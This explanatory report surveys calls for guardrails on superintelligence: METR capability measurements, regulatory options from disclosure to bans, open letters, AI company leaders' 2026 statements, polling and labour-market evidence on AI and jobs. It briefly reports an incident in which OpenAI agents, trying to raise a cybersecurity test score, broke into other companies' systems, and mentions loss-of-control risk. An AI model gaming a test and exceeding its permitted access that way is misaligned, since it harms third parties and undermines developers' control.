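# Calls for guardrails on superintelligence: jobs, misuse and the regulation of frontier AI development

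## What does it mean to put guardrails on the pursuit of superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. Nobody had built such a system by early December 2026, but several of the largest AI companies are trying to. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, officials and heads of AI companies have asked for limits, often called guardrails, on these efforts. The term is loose enough to cover both a law that makes a company publish its safety plan and a law that forbids the company to build superintelligence at all.

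Definitions of superintelligence also vary across bills and campaign statements, and the definition used in a law would determine which systems it covers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that roughly matches people across most mental work but does not necessarily exceed them.

The companies state this goal openly. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in the blog post *Reflections* that the company was starting to aim beyond AGI, "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Six months later Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote in a short statement, *Personal Superintelligence*, that Meta's vision was to "bring personal superintelligence to everyone".

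One possible route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, with little or no human work. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among the companies racing to automate AI research. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says of full self-improvement, "We are not there yet", and adds that it is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. By September, leading labs were calling it near, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

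### Models, compute and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the many numbers inside it, until its output fits the training data well. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as an addition or a multiplication.

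Compute matters to regulators because they can control it. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who wants governments to prevent AGI, argues that software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, while the specialised chips behind the most capable systems are scarce, expensive and very hard to manufacture. With good rules, officials can also count and audit computation with fairly little ambiguity. Aguirre likens large amounts of compute to enriched uranium.

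An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by using software, websites or other tools. Anthropic reports that when a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of its training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude worked through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two to three days the company would normally expect.

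An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer that keeps a model's parameters on its own servers can monitor how customers use the model and shut it off. Developers cannot do this with downloaded copies, which limits what any rule can do after an open-weight model is released.

### How capable the systems are in December 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. No person could read that much, so machines and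 the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, checked it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), issued the next day, certifies the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it, and several independent checking programs had accepted the argument.

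A single proof doesn't show how fast AI is improving. To measure that, most people use the "time horizon" developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is calculated. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the agent's chance of success on a task based on how long it takes the professionals. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

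By Anthropic's account of METR's measurements, a Claude model from March 2024 could complete tasks that take a person about four minutes. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), put public models at up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that this task length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

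A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people; METR notes that agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon may not be able to do every 27-hour job, because METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people METR times also lack the background that an experienced employee brings, as a new hire or a freelancer would. Reliability also varies from task to task. When METR tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, on tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

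Statisticians have also questioned the measure. METR's original method assumes that multiplying the time a task takes a person by ten always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. If so, some of the early growth in time horizons was easier to achieve than it looked, though this doesn't apply to the growth since. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, accounted for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would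 put a 27-hour horizon as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. The rate at which horizons are growing therefore seems better established than how long they are.

AI models do worse on work that a computer cannot mark. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the group's own work. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leading public models on Epoch's capabilities index, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

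So today's systems fall short of superintelligence, and in some respects of AGI. It is harder to say how far short, because nobody knows whether judgement will improve the way coding and mathematics did. Anthropic says that the judgement of a great researcher may require a new idea rather than more compute and data. It also suggests that models might do badly at judgement for a while and then do well, as they have with other skills, but it considers it unclear whether today's training methods could produce that improvement. METR (2026), which examined another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release, was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Partial automation is already having an effect. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's recent progress has been about twice its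 historical pace, with AI responsible for most of the increase.

### From disclosure to a ban

The mildest kind of rule is disclosure, under which a developer must tell the public or the government something about its models but may otherwise carry on as before. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Even companies see some need for openness. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that OpenAI has described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it.

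Testing rules go further and have someone examine a model for dangerous abilities. The White House has set up a voluntary version, which can give the federal government up to 30 days of early access to new models, according to *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026). To stop a dangerous model, a government also needs the power to block its release or order its withdrawal. The US Commerce Department used such a power in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline.

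A speed limit bites earlier, during development. It caps how fast AI capability, or AI-run AI research, may advance. In July 2026, Scribner writes, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a call for governments to set up a coordinated framework to slow risky jumps in capability. (Aguirre uses "speed limit" for something else, a cap built into the chips on how fast a finished model may run.)

In a pause, developers stop some kind of work until a stated condition is met. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused work in 2026 over safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards. A ban is a standing prohibition on developing or deploying a class of AI. Scribner lists a permanent ban on superintelligence among the proposals before Congress.

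This ordering is only rough. A testing rule that required developers to prove a model safe could work as a ban if nobody knew how to do that. A ban that lapses once scientists agree on a safe method is close to a long pause. Whether a rule is binding also matters a great deal, since a developer can decline a voluntary test but not a legal duty to disclose.

Stricter rules draw more opposition. The most common objection in Washington is that slowing American companies would give China an advantage. Anthropic, which has a similar worry, thinks slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up.

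### Rules on use and rules on building

Some rules govern what people do with an existing model. A law might bar employers from letting a model decide on its own whom to fire, or require a person's approval before an agent spends money. Other rules govern which models a company may build. Most of the argument over superintelligence is about this second, more contentious kind.

Aguirre similarly distinguishes AI development that governments should prohibit from AI that they should manage. He would prohibit a runaway to superintelligence, and wants it defined as precisely as possible, with verification and enforcement that work in practice. He would use strong institutions to manage powerful general systems like today's, because they raise too many grey areas for a simple prohibition. He also expects most prohibitions to need international agreement, since a developer can usually avoid a local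 one by moving.

The case for regulating only how models are used, not whether they are built, is that the same abilities can serve good and bad ends. Anthropic reports that one of its models, Mythos Preview, found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in its first weeks of work for defenders. Attackers would value the same skill. A rule against building the model might have kept it from them, but it would also have kept it from defenders.

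Rules on use are hard to enforce against someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. They may also come too late if the danger arises inside the company developing a model, while it is still in training or while staff are using it to build the next one. Developers try to contain that danger by restricting which files and tools a model can reach. But Scribner points out that agents become more useful as they get more access, so users keep asking for looser limits.

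### Jobs, misuse and loss of control

Most calls for guardrails stem from three worries. Anthropic, which is building the technology, raises all three in its essay on self-improvement.

One concern is that if AI can do nearly all mental work better than people, employers may have little reason to pay people for it. Anthropic finds it hard to predict what an economy would look like once human labour was no longer competitive. Safety tests do little to address this problem, because a model could pass all of them, do exactly what its owner asked, and still put the owner's staff out of work.

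Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks or weapons development. Anthropic also mentions mass surveillance by authoritarian governments and influence campaigns that tailor manipulation to each person. Testing and the power to block a release are fairly well suited to preventing misuse, because an examiner can often check whether a model would help attackers before they have access to it.

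Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct or stop. Today's models already misbehave in rare cases. Anthropic worries that these faults could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. It also thinks capable, well-behaved models could instead find safety methods that people have missed, and it is less certain about which will happen than about any other question in the essay. Testing the finished model may come too late to catch these faults, so people who worry most about losing control tend to favour speed limits, pauses or a ban.

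## Who has called for limits, what did they ask for, and does the public agree?

Since 2023, tens of thousands of people have signed statements asking for limits on AI. Some wanted companies to stop training larger models for six months, while others wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence. More than a thousand employees of AI companies asked only for the tools that would make a slowdown possible, without saying when to use them.

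### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories, eventually more than 30,000, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the laboratories to spend that time writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. No company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

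In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The statement didn't commit them to any specific action, which probably made it easier to sign.

The measures that followed were mostly voluntary. In July 2023, leading companies promised the White House they would test models before release, and in November, governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. President Biden did order developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

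Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. He argues that the models of the day could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, so studying their faults would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. That is a reasonable point about safety research, but the signatories wanted more than safety research. Governments could have used the six months to write rules and find auditors, and neither job needs a very capable model.

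### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a much shorter and stronger text. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that developers will build the technology safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

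The statement's preamble defines superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is well above AGI, so the statement does not cover today's models, and the preamble is positive about the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring. It lists concerns ranging from people becoming economically obsolete to lost freedoms, threats to national security and extinction. A person could sign because of any one of these concerns and still find the others far-fetched.

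The 2023 pause letter would have let companies resume work after six months unless someone intervened. The main change in the 2025 statement is that the prohibition would stay until both conditions were met. The condition about the public also goes beyond safety, since voters could refuse superintelligence to keep their jobs even if every scientist agreed it would be harmless.

The signatories come from an unusually wide political range. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among the signatories, and called the group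 the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. It reported over 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. The total has since passed 71,000, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition. Petitions attract people who already agree, so the total is weak evidence of public opinion. The fact that Bannon and Rice signed the same statement is more informative.

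No chief executive of a leading AI company was among the signatories at the launch, although three had signed the extinction sentence two years earlier. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives reasons that would explain his absence. He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think that companies could not build it safely.

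Other critics objected to the wording. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI, said the statement was too vague to turn into policy. The statement sets no test for either condition, and leaves open which scientists count, how many of them make a broad consensus, and who would declare one. "Public buy-in" could mean a poll, a referendum or an act of parliament, in one country or in all of them. A sympathetic panel could quickly lift the prohibition under a loose reading of these conditions, but a strict reading would make it permanent, because experts on AI risk disagree about so much.

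The organisers reply that they were not drafting a law. According to the preamble, the aim was to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as a request for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense. That is a fair defence of a petition, but any legislature that took up the idea would still have to choose a test. Russell's description also fits poorly with the word "prohibition" and leaves out the public's veto.

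### What company leaders said in 2026

The leaders of AI companies have moved much closer to the petitioners' position in the past year, though nearly always on the condition that their rivals do the same. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. In the same month, however, Amodei (2026) still complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

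In its June essay on self-improving AI, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. Checking would be hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The Statement on Superintelligence does not include these details.

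No checking system of this kind exists yet, so Anthropic's expectation does not commit it to anything today. The company could pause alone, but it argues that this would mostly change who leads. Felstead (2026) warned that US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might also prevent a coordinated pause.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They write that society "may need the option to buy time", but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Journalists described the statement as a call for help with a slowdown plan, which may suggest a broader request than the one the signatories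 made (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories' personal comments show how much disagreement the statement's careful wording had to accommodate. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would make the possible need for coordination common knowledge. He also wanted companies to start designing the coordination mechanisms themselves, without waiting for the US government.

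Sam Altman changed his tone after an accident at his company, OpenAI. Its agents, trying on their own initiative to score higher on a cybersecurity test, broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," he told a podcast, to give society time to strengthen its defenses against what the new models can do.

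The same breach helped persuade Amodei that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He writes in his September essay that two things changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a more capable group of agents, as badly misaligned as the ones at OpenAI, could have done catastrophic damage.

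He adds that companies could keep training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps. Anthropic could take one of them alone, and it committed at once to embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Limits on the pace of progress would need the agreement of the other companies in democratic countries, probably with government help, and worldwide limits would need some understanding with authoritarian states. In his November essay he turned the plan into five principles for legislation.

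Rivals endorsed the September essay quickly. The four biggest laboratories came out for a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis did so in social media posts. Posting takes little effort, so the companies' later actions are better evidence of their commitment. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that OpenAI had also committed to embedded evaluators and was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. By late November, Musk was again boasting about SpaceX's progress towards superintelligence, according to Giella (2026) in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*.

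Not everyone in the industry agreed even in September. Three days after Amodei's essay appeared, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued against a slowdown at a conference in San Francisco. His advice was to "run as fast as you can", as quoted from the Guardian in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He has also opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

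Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in an essay on the social network X on November 22 that superintelligence will arrive soon and that how people respond over the next year will matter greatly. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over AI a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Both phrases describe extreme cases, and the first does not cover constrained self-improvement. He was most critical of his own industry. Giella reports that he accused it of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable, and that he rejected any "handover" of society to AI. Meta's official aim is still to give superintelligence to everyone.

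### Are the warnings a form of marketing?

Many critics think the companies' warnings are advertising, because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful and so impresses customers and investors. A separate accusation is regulatory capture, meaning that companies frighten lawmakers into passing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes this second accusation in its subtitle: Amodei's "doomsday fears conveniently crush his competition".

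Critics can point to the timing of Amodei's call for everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. If all companies slow down together, the leader stays in the lead. Amodei's own essay gives this criticism some support, since he lists as one attraction of coordinated pacing that developers would get time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

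If the companies' calls for limits were hype, we would expect them to exaggerate what their models can do, but they mostly haven't needed to. METR's independent tests also show rapid progress, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as correct. Forecasts are easier to exaggerate. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, disputes that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. This objection is better than the one about the companies' motives because evidence could settle it.

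Some of the warnings come from people without something to sell, which is evidence that they are more than a sales technique. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, gave up on the industry days before Amodei's essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The employees who signed in July are weaker evidence, since many people at AI companies own shares in their employers.

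Several religious leaders, who also have no stake in the industry, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure the responsibility of the people behind them, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). In his view, many of the ethical principles are already known, and the main thing missing is institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

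If the leading company were seeking regulatory capture, the companies behind it would be expected to object to its proposals. OpenAI was, by Karpf's account, losing ground to Anthropic, yet it backed the slowdown and accepted the evaluators. It had also paused its own training in July, an expensive step to take just for publicity. Amodei was already working on AI risks in 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

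The timing of a warning is poor evidence for either side, because almost any date can look suspicious. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Wang published his warning in the week that the Nasdaq stock index lost its entire gain for 2026. Readers could see that as a bad moment to alarm investors or as an attempt to persuade them that AI was still worth the money. Similarly, Huang's company sells the chips that a faster race would use, but few people take that as proof that he is wrong.

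The charge of marketing looks partly right about incentives but mostly wrong about why the warnings were made. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, uses it to argue against regulation. He has said that Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that models would have to wait for approval while China carried on without such constraints. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised, and that talk of "messaging and marketing" misses this.

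Karpf's conclusion is the opposite of Sacks's. He agrees with Amodei that the commercial race makes serious harm more likely, so he does not want the industry to police itself. If the companies' motives are suspect, that seems a better reason to have outsiders write the rules than to have no rules.

### What the public wants

American polls show broad support for limits, but the size of the majority and what it supports depend on the question. The most recent large poll is from the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, which interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, shortly after the executives' declarations. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives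 more figures. The table compares this poll with two from 2025.

| Question, in paraphrase | Answer | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
| How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
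| How important is it that the government promotes innovation? | About half extremely or very important | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
| How important is it that the government competes with China? | Slightly under half extremely or very important | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
| When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until proven safe, or never; 5% for fast, unregulated development | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025, 2,000 adults |
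| Would you keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes; 9% would rather have speed, even with fewer rules | Gallup, spring 2025, over 3,000 adults |

Two polls produced the figure of 64%, but they asked different questions. AP-NORC asked about the current pace of AI in general, not about remedies, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want anything from more disclosure to a ban. The Future of Life Institute asked about superhuman AI, which does not exist yet, and its 64% combines people who would never allow it with people who would allow it once it was proved safe. Few people will defend building something before it is shown to be safe, so that wording probably raises the total. The institute was also campaigning for a prohibition at the time.

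Ratings of importance have a different weakness, because respondents can call human control, jobs and economic growth all very important without giving anything up. Gallup's question included a trade-off, and 80% chose the rules even if they meant slower development. But "rules for safety and data security" sounds much milder than a prohibition, and slower development is a rather abstract sacrifice. A harder question would be whether people would accept a later cure for a disease, or a Chinese lead, in exchange for a pause. The low rating for competing with China suggests that the main argument in Washington against limits carries less weight with the public, though respondents were not weighing one goal against the other.

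Among voters surveyed, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too fast. The margin of error is 2.9 points for the whole sample and wider for each party, so the Republican figure is only weak evidence of a majority. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, protecting workers and innovation, but differed more on environmental harm and foreign competition.

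The Statement on Superintelligence makes strong public buy-in a condition for building the technology, and these numbers fall far short of that. It is less clear whom people would trust to set the limits. Only 31% approve of Trump's handling of AI. In a question about which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said neither could be trusted.

People also have different reasons for these answers. About as many respondents wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was jobs, including his own. He could picture a train of self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

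## What does the evidence say about AI and jobs?

Theusch's worry about driverless trucks has many precedents. Since the industrial revolution, machines have taken over one kind of work after another, and people have moved on to other kinds. The newer fear is about office work. Some forecasters expect AI to remove many of the junior jobs in which graduates learn a profession. Others expect AI to eventually do all mental work more cheaply than people, leaving office workers with no other office jobs to move to. Researchers can already test the forecasts about junior jobs against employment data, but those data are poor evidence about the more extreme forecast because it depends on AI that nobody has built.

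### How the forecasts have fared

In the best-known forecast, Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could wipe out about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (recounted in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of American payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). Amodei's 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, makes a different claim, that there is "a decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss. Either could come true without the other. For example, half of all junior office jobs could disappear while the people who would have held them find other work.

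Shorter-term forecasts of job losses from AI have mostly been too high. In 2026 Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that the year's graduates could face "the highest unemployment rate among them in years", even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked the unemployment figures for June, July and August and found no spike. They also note that Altman has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now than it has.

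Companies overestimated how much AI would reduce their own staff. In a McKinsey survey about a year ago, 32% of respondents thought AI would reduce their staff numbers over the following year. When McKinsey asked again in 2026, only 14% said it had done so, and two-thirds had seen little or no change (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*). Still, about one respondent in seven reported a reduction, which is evidence against Jensen Huang's claim that talk of AI reducing jobs is "complete nonsense".

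Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030 and is harder to judge. In the occupations where AI can do the most, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. At that pace, the forecast would be badly wrong. But the models are improving so quickly that there is little reason to expect job losses to be the same each year.

Longer-term forecasts are less alarming about the total number of jobs. The McKinsey report *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. Even so, about 11 million workers (range 6 million to 16 million) might have to change occupation, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

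### Fewer openings for young workers

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if growth had continued along its path from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the shortfall comes mostly from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

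A count of missing jobs depends on the trend used to calculate it. *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic*, an earlier paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, criticised a similar count of more than five million for the whole economy. According to that paper, the old trend included a boost from falling unemployment that could not have continued. The 2005–19 path used here includes a deep recession as well as a long recovery, so the problem is probably milder. The estimate still cannot identify a cause, and the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

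Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August with data through June from ADP, a payroll company. They followed the same set of firms from January 2021, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks an AI model could affect, and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while employment in the other three groups grew about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 this gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

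The gap came from hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before. The declines were largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This fits the theory that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates offer, more easily than what people learn on the job.

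Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose about 6% over the period, and employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 4%. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw growing evidence in September that the wider American labour market was regaining momentum.

A study of office occupations would miss graduates who cannot find office jobs and may work in cafés instead. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper, therefore tracked graduates in whatever work they found. They rated each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates used to enter and how many of the tasks in those jobs AI could perform. Hill (2026) summarises their results in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*. After ChatGPT's release, graduates of the most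 exposed majors became less likely to find work straight away, their earnings fell substantially, and more of them took jobs in shops, hotels and restaurants. The differences shrank with time since graduation but did not disappear within the period studied. Hill also notes that earnings in the most exposed majors had begun to weaken before ChatGPT's release.

### How much of this is due to AI?

Office hiring had reasons other than AI to fall in 2022. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates in March, which made it more expensive for companies to expand. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to pull back. Both changes hit many of the occupations that AI can affect, so anyone who simply compared hiring before and after would mistake their effects for AI's.

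Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for causes other than AI in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in each broad group of occupations. Workers in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk than construction workers, for example. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and their risk levelled off afterwards. When Frank and colleagues allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, accounting for the period after ChatGPT explained almost nothing more.

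Insurance claims miss people who never got a first job, the group the payroll study is about, so Frank and colleagues also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT. However, the job histories end in December 2024, when AI agents could complete only short tasks, so they cannot rule out a larger effect since then.

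Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the same explanations and got a different answer. When they compared occupations that had been similarly sensitive to interest rates before 2020, the decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations stayed at 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. They concede that this measure of sensitivity mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. Removing technology firms made little difference. The pandemic boom explains part of the fall. Exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and have lost about 30 since, so the last 17 points cannot be a return to normal. The gap also kept widening after interest rates stabilised and then fell, which is evidence against rates being the main cause.

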